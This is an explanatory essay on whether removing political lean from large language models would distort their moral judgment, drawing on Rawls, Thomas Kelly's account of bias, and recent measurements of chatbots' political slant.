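# Whether removing political bias from an AI model would distort its moral judgment

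## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral and political questions. Their answers can favor one political side's positions, a tendency called a political lean whether or not it is a fault. Governments and developers want models that favor no side. One approach is to equalize stances, which means altering a model until it backs all sides equally often or gives their positions equal standing. People disagree about whether a model altered this way would still judge moral questions well.

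Suppose one user asks a model whether slavery is wrong, and another asks whether the death penalty is wrong. Almost everyone wants a plain verdict on slavery, but many people would rather have the arguments from both sides of the death penalty debate and no verdict. Developers' rules make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a model asked "Should euthanasia be legal?" should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. When asked "Should slavery be legal?", the model should clearly state that slavery is wrong.

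One obvious difference between the death penalty and slavery is that today's parties divide over only the first. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, found support at 84% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. But parties once divided over slavery too. In its first presidential platform, in 1856, the Republican Party asserted that Congress had the right and duty to ban slavery from the territories as a relic of barbarism. Four years later the Breckinridge faction of the Democratic Party, in its *Democratic Platform of 1860*, insisted that citizens could settle in any territory with their "property" and that the federal government had a duty to protect it. By then the quarrel over the territories had ended the Whig Party and split the Democrats, according to *The Crisis of the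 1850s*, an online history. Anyone who treats party division as a sufficient reason for balance has to accept that a model in 1860 should have been balanced about slavery.

OpenAI instead asks whether the question concerns a fundamental human rights violation. That seems like a better test, but opponents of the death penalty say that execution is such a violation, so applying the test requires first judging which claims of violation are sound. OpenAI is wary of making too many judgments of this kind, though even a short list of exceptions requires a few. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

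### Where a model's tendencies come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model learns patterns in how people write about slavery, for example, because those patterns help it predict text, so nobody has to teach it a doctrine about slavery at this stage. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

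Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on examples of the answers the developer wants. People write some of these examples and models generate others. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a written constitution at several stages of the model's training, and Claude itself uses the constitution to generate training data. A company can thus use thousands of model-generated examples to train a model on its stated values.

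Many developers add a step that relies on a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the idealized mathematics, an answer's new probability is its old probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1:

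new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β sets how strongly the reward changes the model's answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to condemn or defend the death penalty, β is 1, and the reward model scores the condemnation one point higher. The probability that the model condemns it then rises from 50% to about 73%. The tendencies the model learned in pretraining still affect the result. If it had started out ten times as likely to defend the death penalty as to condemn it, the same reward would raise the probability of condemnation only from 9% to about 21%.

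Pretraining also has an influence through the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same human preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom". When the team trained its own reward models on identical data, the difference between the Gemma and Llama families persisted.

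The best clue to where a model's political leaning comes from is its training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. In the main pretraining collection for one of them, Olmo 3, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, with the rest neutral or nonpolitical. Its first fine-tuning set had a smaller share of political documents but a more lopsided mix, with 2.27% leaning left and 0.36% leaning right. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. Most of the base models already showed this pattern. Law and order, the issue nearest to the death penalty, had the weakest stance in both the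 data and the models.

The study covers only eight issues, and the researchers did not change the data to see whether the model's answers would change too, so the correlation does not establish a cause. Ceron and colleagues also do not conclude that developers should balance the data. They point out that giving every opinion an equal chance to flourish could include apologies for Nazism.

### Moral foundations

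A lean in values need not be a lean in party politics, and psychologists have a scheme that helps to keep the two apart. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (some researchers write "sanctity" for the last). Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, summarize the theory and its main rival, on which nearly all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" cluster. Loyalty, authority and purity form a "binding" cluster, which goes with conservatism in studies of people. Christian and colleagues found that the models' preferences cut across these clusters: when the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and purity higher. (With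 prompts that asked for something bad, only care showed the expected reversal, so the result for the other four is less secure.)

The scheme describes what people care about but does not show who is right. In the death penalty debate, both sides appeal to fairness, but one means punishment in proportion to the crime and the other means equal treatment of defendants. They also disagree about facts, which counting moral concerns will not settle. In the Pew survey, 77% of Republicans but only 23% of Democrats said that Black and White people are equally likely to receive a death sentence for similar crimes.

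### Reflective moral judgment

Deciding which of a model's tendencies are worth keeping requires an account of good moral judgment that is more than a list of approved answers. The American political philosopher John Rawls offers an influential one in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999). He begins with "considered judgments", those made under conditions that favor getting things right. He sets aside judgments made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or by someone who stands to gain from the answer. He holds that some of the remaining judgments are so firm that any theory of justice has to fit them, at least provisionally. His examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He thinks people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth.

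A person then looks for general principles that would yield these judgments. Some principles and judgments will conflict, so the person goes back and forth, revising one or the other until they fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can disrupt it, and even the firmest starting points are open to revision.

Rawls's early essay *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) gives a small example of the process. People often think badly of someone for a trait the person had no choice about, such as a timid temperament. If someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for things they had no choice about, many will, on reflection, withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

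A reflective moral judgment is a moral view that survives scrutiny of the facts, the arguments, its consistency with other views and the cases against it. Rawls distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium, which philosophers call narrow and wide. A person reaches the narrow kind by merely removing inconsistencies from what they already believe, and the wide kind by facing all the plausible alternatives and the philosophical arguments for them. A slaveholder might well have reached narrow equilibrium. Moral philosophers seek the wide kind, though Rawls doubts that anyone fully attains it and leaves open whether everyone who did would agree.

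Conventional opinion is whatever most people in a society believe, which is different from reflective judgment. People easily mistake one for the other because a view that nobody around them disputes feels tested, even though it may never have been. Conventional opinion is also hard to measure. In the Pew survey, 68% of Americans said that the death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder. *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from the same summer in which 52% called it morally acceptable. The two questions were worded differently, and the survey method may matter too, since support used to be 9 to 13 points lower in Pew's telephone surveys than in its online ones.

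The opinion of educated people is harder to tell apart from reflective judgment, because they have often met the arguments and can give reasons when asked. Rawls suggests that describing "one (educated) person's sense of justice" would be a good beginning for a theory. Yet in the 1951 essay he says a competent moral judge needs no more than normal intelligence, but must also know the facts, have an open mind and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. He also writes there that reserving moral competence for some race, class or institutional group is a mark of ideology.

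In Pew's figures, support for the death penalty among Democrats falls from 60% of those with a high school education or less to 36% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans it falls from 87% to 81%. If education lowered support mainly by making people reflect, we would expect a large drop in both parties. More likely, educated Democrats are a social group with its own views, though a single survey can't rule out that they have also thought harder about this question. Mistaking a group's views for the results of reflection is a real risk with language models, because people who write a lot supply a lot of the training text. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training on mostly English text can tilt models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

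Rawls's conditions also suggest a better way to distinguish the two requests. Slaveholders stood to gain from slavery, and a platform that counted human beings as property gave their interests no weight. The fact that the parties disagreed in 1860 is therefore poor evidence that careful and impartial people did. The death penalty may be different. At least a quarter of American adults favor it without believing that it deters serious crime (66% favor it and only 39% think it deters), so correcting a belief about deterrence would leave much of its support in place. Some of the disagreement might survive any amount of reflection, but it might not, and opponents would add that the interests of innocent people on death row get too little weight today.

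### Two worries about distortion

Critics of equalizing stances point out that a moral insight can be held by only one party for a time, as opposition to slavery was. An adjustment based on political side does not distinguish insights from prejudices, so it will weaken both. It may also weaken the model's judgment on other issues, because the concerns that lead a model to condemn one practice apply to many others. On this view, a developer who evens out the stances removes some of what the model gets right and cannot know how much.

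Defenders of removing political bias worry about the source of the model's lean. It came from the people who wrote the training text, the people who compared answers, and the company that chose the examples, none of whom were picked for moral insight. Defenders argue that calling the result moral judgment mistakes one social group's conventions for the results of reflection and passes them on to everyone who uses the model. On this view, the model's moral judgment is already distorted, and equalizing its stances would undo some of the distortion.

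Both sides assume that a language model has some moral judgment to distort, though a skeptic could say it only imitates moral talk. Yu and colleagues tested this in 14 models. For each moral foundation, they found a corresponding direction in the model's internal activity and pushed the activity along it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily with the size of the push. So the models contain some organized structure that an intervention could damage, but this is far from showing that the structure amounts to good judgment.

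The standard for calling a change a distortion is also in doubt. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so for them a change distorts a model's judgment when it moves the model away from those truths. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but they can still ask whether a change has left the model less informed, for instance by making it treat a well-established fact about sentencing as an open question because the political parties disagree about it. They can also ask whether the model has become less coherent, so that it condemns slavery in 1860 but is evasive about forced labor now. Rawls argued similarly in 1951 that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether a reasonable method exists for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist. Someone who thinks that moral judgments only express attitudes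 can therefore still hold that a model's judgment about the death penalty has become worse if the model has stopped weighing the risk of executing an innocent person.

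## When a political lean counts as a bias

Calling a political lean a bias implies that something has gone wrong, but researchers who measure the leans of language models often do not say what. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a study of eleven models, notes that earlier work offered no clear definition of political bias. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the number of studies reporting a left-wing bias as convincing evidence that the bias exists, and only then asks what it consists of. But the number of studies that find a lean does not by itself make the lean a fault. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that political scientists avoid the term "political bias". In statistics, a bias is a gap between an estimate and the truth, whereas political bias usually means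 a gap between a model and neutrality, which nobody has defined well.

### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The modern uses of the word, he explains, come from lawn bowls, where players rolled balls with lead in one side so that they curved away from a straight path. By Kelly's definition, a judge who occasionally convicts an innocent person because of faulty evidence is not biased, unless she does it because she assumes that defendants of one race are guilty.

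Kelly distinguishes two senses of "bias". In the pejorative sense, calling a referee biased is a criticism, because referees ought to be impartial. In the non-pejorative sense, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is biased because it departs from the standard set by fair coins, but calling it biased is not a criticism. The philosopher Louise Antony (2022) treats the non-pejorative sense as basic, so that a bias is a bent or tendency. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, develops a similar view, on which biases are the assumptions that let a mind or machine choose among conclusions that fit its evidence equally well. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is why shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. Learning algorithms also need such assumptions to generalize beyond the examples they have seen, so a language model without bias in this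 sense would be neither possible nor desirable.

Selim Berker doubts that the word "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly relies on the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses to deal with apparent counterexamples to his account and to answer skepticism about the external world. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction fails for both purposes. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that some non-evaluative uses of the word are legitimate.

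Their dispute matters for models because it is easy to confuse the two senses of "bias". Suppose a model gives answers that people associate with the left to 70 of 100 questions. A researcher who calls this a bias may mean only that 70 is not 50, as with the coin, but readers will hear a criticism and conclude that the developer should fix it. A fair coin lands heads half the time by definition, but nothing comparable makes 50–50 the correct score for a model. Whoever is right about the word, it is safer to call the tendency a lean and keep "bias" for the fault.

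Kelly's definition also seems to cover too much. Someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm without being biased. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and always penalizes the attacker when the defender is at fault. He does this to both teams equally often, so he is incompetent but favors neither team. Kelly replies that he is sharpening a loose concept for theoretical use, so his definition need not match ordinary speech in marginal cases. He also observes that many biases violate symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike.

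Errors count as political bias only if they favor one political side. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models 48 real Swiss referendum questions. Two of the models voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. That is a strong aversion to change, and perhaps a bad one, but it isn't a political bias because it doesn't favor either side.

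It is harder to say whether the relevant norm is truth or evidence. People who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were following their evidence, and the reviewer denies that they were biased. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that a social environment can make people biased even if their reasoning works perfectly. A language model raises the same problem if its training perfectly reproduces the patterns in a lopsided collection of text. Following misleading evidence can excuse a person, which matters when we are deciding whether to blame them. Users of a model have less reason to care about excuses. They want to know whether its answers are reliably off in one direction, and the developer can check those answers against evidence from outside the training text. Kelly's view is therefore more useful for models.

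### Why accusations of bias depend on the accuser's views

A critic who thinks a model is wrong about policing, taxes and immigration, each time in the left's favor, has good reason to call it biased, even without knowing how the developer trained it, because a run of errors in one direction is a systematic departure from the truth. Someone who thinks the same answers are true will see no bias in the model and may well think the critic is biased. Kelly calls attributions of bias "perspectival" because whom we call biased depends on what we think is true about the issue. He thinks it is often rational to attribute bias this way. According to a Public Discourse essay on his book, Kelly means that people with contrary political views are each bound to think the other biased. Strictly, a single disagreement only commits them to thinking the other mistaken.

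People also tend to miss their own biases because, as Johnson explains, they check their views against norms they already accept and find that the views comply. The Public Discourse essayist, who opposes abortion, recalls a pro-choice colleague who could not see how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether she would be just as puzzled about a pro-choice professor, she said, "But that's different," and went back to her office.

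A similar problem can arise when developers use models to grade models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which the company's GPT-5 thinking model scored answers, including its own, for political bias. OpenAI gave the grader detailed instructions and used reference answers to check its accuracy. These steps help, but if the grader, the instructions and the reference answers share a slant, the scores will not reveal it.

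The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that if each side has equal reason to accuse the other of bias, perhaps both should become less confident. Kelly's *Bias Defended* (2024) maintains that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally better placed to resist this pressure. The reviewer compares such a person to a blindfolded man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. He points north every time, but from his own point of view he is guessing. The reviewer's point seems right for public disputes about a model. A developer whose model happens to be unbiased still has to show critics something they can check, so it must specify the norm the model is supposed to meet.

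### Four norms that a lean may breach

People who call a model biased usually have one of four norms in mind.

By one standard, a model is biased if its views differ much from those of the general public. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with a representative sample of American voters, among other groups, but did not argue that models ought to agree with the voters.

A model should be as confident in a claim as the evidence warrants, whichever political side favors it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used standards they developed with experts to build an automated grader for answers about the news. One failure it checks for is false equivalence, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals.

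A model should apply the same standards to each side. Researchers often test this with paired prompts that differ only in political side. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, checks whether a model cites specific articles of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, for one party but refers only vaguely to "international law" for the other.

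One way to judge whether a political lean is a bias is to ask whether the model does what its developer promised. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The company's bias test looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing to engage without good reason. The test does not measure factual accuracy, so a false answer could in principle get a perfect score.

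These norms can conflict. Suppose one user asks a model who pays for a tariff, and it answers that domestic buyers pay most of it. Most economists who studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 reached that conclusion. Donald Trump has often said that foreign countries pay, so in the United States the model's answer is currently associated with the left. Suppose also that most of the public agrees with Trump. Another user asks whether the death penalty is morally justified for murder, and the model says no.

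| Norm | "Domestic buyers pay most of a tariff" | "The death penalty is not justified" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching public opinion | Breach, on the supposition above | Breach, since most Americans in the 2026 Pew survey said it is justified |
| Matching the evidence | No breach | Evidence alone does not settle the question |
| Treating sides alike | Depends on the model's other answers | Depends on the model's other answers |
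| Doing what OpenAI promised | No breach | Breach, because the model gives a political opinion as its own |

A single answer isn't enough to tell whether a model treats both sides alike. A tester could compare the tariff answer with the model's response to the left-coded claim that shareholders alone pay corporate taxes. Most economists think workers bear part of the cost through lower wages. A model that corrects the claim about tariffs but not the one about corporate taxes is holding the sides to different standards, even though its answer about tariffs is true. For the death penalty, a tester could ask for the best essay on each side. A model that says no when asked for a verdict might still write two equally good essays.

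Different treatment is not always a fault, however. A judge who convicts only when the evidence is strong is not biased, because the cases differ in a way that matters. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, graded 14.5% of the pro and con pairs in their test as asymmetric, with the asymmetries concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change. If the model is asked to defend a well-established climate finding in one half of a pair and to deny it in the other, the evidence norm requires some asymmetry.

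A promise binds only whoever made it, so a company that advertised a chatbot with firm conservative opinions would break no promise if its model defended the death penalty. What a model ought to do also depends on its role at the time. Kelly imagines Frieda, who is sure before a trial begins that the defendant is guilty because she saw him commit the crime. She would be biased as a judge but not as a witness. Similarly, if a user asks for a debate speech against the death penalty, the model should write a one-sided speech. Goldfarb and colleagues count a refusal to argue the requested side as a failure of neutrality.

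A model that presented both sides of every question would keep OpenAI's promise on the death penalty, but on the tariff it would produce the false equivalence that Goldfarb and colleagues penalize. This is why they use separate standards for factual questions and "should" questions. Two experts who applied the standards independently reached an agreement score of 0.72 on whether answers were neutral, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.65 on which way the failing answers leaned, just short of the team's threshold. So people can apply such a standard fairly consistently, but that does not make it the right standard, and the team does not claim that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

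### An invented example with 100 questions

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a developer equalizes stances without choosing among these norms. A model answers 100 political questions, each with one left-coded and one right-coded answer, and gives the left-coded answer to 70. Evidence settles 30 of the questions. The model answers all 30 correctly, and 25 of those answers are left-coded. The other 70 questions are about values, and the model gives 45 left-coded and 25 right-coded answers to them.

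Reaching 50–50 takes 20 flips from left to right. If the developer ignores the difference between fact and value and spreads the flips evenly over the 70 left-coded answers, the number of correct answers that become wrong is

20 × 25/70 ≈ 7

The model now gets about 23 of the 30 factual questions right instead of all 30. The developer is unlikely to avoid this drop by luck. If the developer picks the 20 answers at random, the chance of picking none of the 25 correct ones is about 1 in 50,000.

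A more careful developer could leave the facts alone and flip 20 of the 45 left-coded value answers. The model would then score 50–50 with no factual errors, but its value answers would be 25 left-coded and 45 right-coded. It would lean right on values to make up for facts that happen to favor the left. The developer could instead balance only the value questions, which takes 10 flips and leaves 35 answers on each side. The total would then be 60–40, and anyone who counts left-coded answers would still report a left lean.

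The example favors the model by assuming it is right about every factual question. If some of its left-coded factual answers were wrong, some flips would correct them. But blind flipping improves factual accuracy only if more than half of those answers are wrong, and a developer who knew that would do better to fix just the wrong ones. An even total is also weak evidence that a model is moderate, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that strongly partisan positions on different topics can offset each other and make real models look moderate overall.

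### Whether questions of value have a norm

About 13 of the 20 evenly spread flips fall on questions of value, and whether they do any damage depends on what counts as a correct answer to those questions. On one view, value questions have no correct answers, so no political lean on them can be an error.

If that were true, the model's split of 45 to 25 would be harmless, but so would any other split, including one in which the developer reversed all 45 answers. Nobody could fault the model for leaning or require it to give 35 answers on each side. People who say that models should be balanced because values are subjective are still relying on a norm, probably fairness to users who disagree.

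The claim is also too broad. Whether slavery is wrong is a question of value, and a model that defended slavery would be making a serious error. Anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts, can also call it a serious error.

Some norms apply to answers about values even when people disagree about what is right. One is consistency. *Poli-Bias* gives the example of a model that uses "constitutes war crimes" for one party and "may constitute violations" for another. If both parties did the same thing in the same circumstances, the model has made an error, whichever view of the ethics of war is correct. Another norm is factual accuracy. A model that defends the death penalty only on the grounds that it deters murder should reconsider if the evidence shows that it does not. A developer's promise also applies, but only to what the model tells users, so a model that volunteers its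 opinion of the death penalty may break the promise even if the opinion is sound.

These norms leave many questions of value open. Two people can both be consistent and well informed and still disagree about the death penalty, and no norm that both accept determines which answer is right. One of them may be mistaken, but counting a model's left-leaning answers doesn't show how many mistakes it has made.

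Suppose that each of the 70 value questions has a correct answer. Someone who thinks that 80% of the model's left-coded value answers are correct will expect the 13 flips to produce a net loss of about 8 correct answers. Someone who thinks that only 20% are correct will expect a net gain of about 8. They disagree about whether the flips repair the model because they disagree about the value questions themselves, as one would expect from Kelly's account. But even if only 20% are correct, the 7 factual answers that the model now gets wrong nearly cancel the gain. Someone who holds that view should therefore prefer that the developer correct particular answers, for reasons that others can examine, rather than equalize the number of left-coded and right-coded answers.

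## How far today's models lean, and measured from where

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put 30 political questions to each of six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
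|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave one exclusively right-leaning answer, and Gemini gave none. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. One of them, on transgender rights, matched the public stance of Elon Musk, who has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left's side. Small gaps in the table mean little, because there were 30 questions and Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

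This test counts a model as balanced if it gives each side an argument, however good or bad the arguments are. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Gemini's answer scores better on the Post's measure than a plain no, though many people would think it worse. The Decoder similarly objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

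### A replication of the Post's test

A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the Post's conditions step by step. Some of those conditions were in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Besides the 30-word limit, the prompt told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. Few real users ask for anything like this.

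| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | about the same | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit's effect makes sense, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. The critic also suspected that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided answers, because essays usually argue for one position, but the differences in that comparison were within the margin of error.

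The last row depends on what counts as a fringe question. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. The question about military conquest was dropped because most Republicans also reject conquest. The published percentages suggest that the filter removed about a third of the questions, and that GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to roughly two-thirds of those. All of Claude's remaining left-only answers were to fringe questions.

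Removing these questions makes sense if the aim is to detect partisanship, since a model that opposes wars of conquest agrees with most people in both parties. But the filter's baseline is current public opinion, so in 1860 it might well have kept the question of slavery in the territories.

The critic still found a lean. An answer can mention both sides and still clearly favor one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers to the remaining questions under stricter criteria. By their scores, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left's arguments.

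Some of that could come from the wording of the questions. One asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", so a moderate answer in favor of academic freedom might count as left-leaning. Each answer was therefore also scored as a whole, including its evidence, framing, hedges and conclusion. By this measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of center, though only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 15.8% were center-left and 81.1% were evenhanded.

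Of the same GPT-5.5 answers, 15.8% leave out the right's arguments and 67.4% lean left overall, because GPT-5.5 usually presented the conservative case and then mildly favored the left. The 15.8% matters more to people who want a model to inform users about both positions, and the 67.4% to those who worry about models nudging users.

The second number is also less certain. It is fairly easy to check whether an answer omits one side, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels on that point. More judgment is needed to decide whether a two-sided answer is slightly left of center, and the judges here were newer models from the same two companies. The critic reviewed some of the scores by hand, but a slant shared by the judges and the models they graded could still affect the result.

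### Slant as Americans perceive it

Another approach is to ask people. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring perceived slant*, collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the respondents did not see the models' names, so their opinions of the companies could not have affected the ratings.

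Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), a Stanford article about the study, reports that they saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

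Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and one of the researchers, describes a later round in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. That round covered the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok now had the strongest left-leaning slant, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models whose results are broken down by party.

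The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of the study. If Kelly is right that people judge bias by their own views, Republicans would call left-leaning answers slanted even if the slant was small. Democrats don't have that reason to see a left-leaning slant, but many of them did. They may also have thought the answers were correct, since the study asked about slant and not about truth.

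Westwood and colleagues do not think people were simply mistaking facts for slant, because most of their topics involve trade-offs between values that facts cannot resolve. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life always has value. It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. They saw no slant in the answer from Google's model, which gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

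The baseline here is what Americans in 2025 perceived as neutral. People elsewhere or in another decade may judge neutrality differently. Hall accepts that an accurate answer can seem slanted and a false one can seem neutral. He also gives an example of misplaced neutrality from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem, and Gemini later scored well for perceived neutrality, but a survey of perceived slant on contested topics would not have caught this error.

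When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents found them more neutral. Republicans then reported slightly more interest in using the models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality than answers slanted toward either side.

### Paired prompts and the developers' own tests

Paired prompts let a tester check whether a model treats two political sides differently without deciding where the political center is. The tester compares two answers from the same model, for example an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policies and one for the Republicans'. If the first is three careful paragraphs and the second is a few bullet points, the model has treated the sides differently.

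Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and requests for an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. On the main measure, equal engagement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

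The comparison may have favored Claude. Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct its own models to be politically even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Gemini's top score is therefore more impressive than it looks, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret.

Hall objects to companies using their own models as graders, and says that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of the American public. Anthropic reports that when GPT-5 graded the same answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, but two models with similar training could give the same wrong grades. The two models also applied the criteria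 differently in places, and their grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

In June 2026 Anthropic published even-handedness results for three newer Claude models in the system card for Sonnet 5, the technical document that accompanied its release. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another. All three did better when they could reason at length before answering, which had made no significant difference in the 2025 test. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the requests and presented opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

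Opus 4.8 also gave left-only answers to 43% of the Post's questions. It could do that and still treat paired requests alike, because paired requests test whether a model writes an equally good speech for whichever side the user chooses. The Post's questions did not specify a side, so they showed which arguments the model gives when it has room for only one or two.

OpenAI varies the slant of the user's question in its own test. It uses five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. In one immigration question the user asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and in another the user says the country "is being invaded". The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the five faults OpenAI defined, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst,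 and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, scored above zero.

Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused few problems. Charged questions caused more, and charged liberal questions skewed the models' answers more than charged conservative ones. The Post's test could not detect this lean because it appears only in how a model responds to the user's politics.

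OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in a sample of real use showed signs of political bias. This is far below the Post's 80%, partly because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The rest of the gap comes from what each test counts. OpenAI looks for faults such as volunteering a political opinion, and it excluded answers that rely on web search. A short answer with one side's arguments may count as a fault by OpenAI's criteria, depending on what the user requested.

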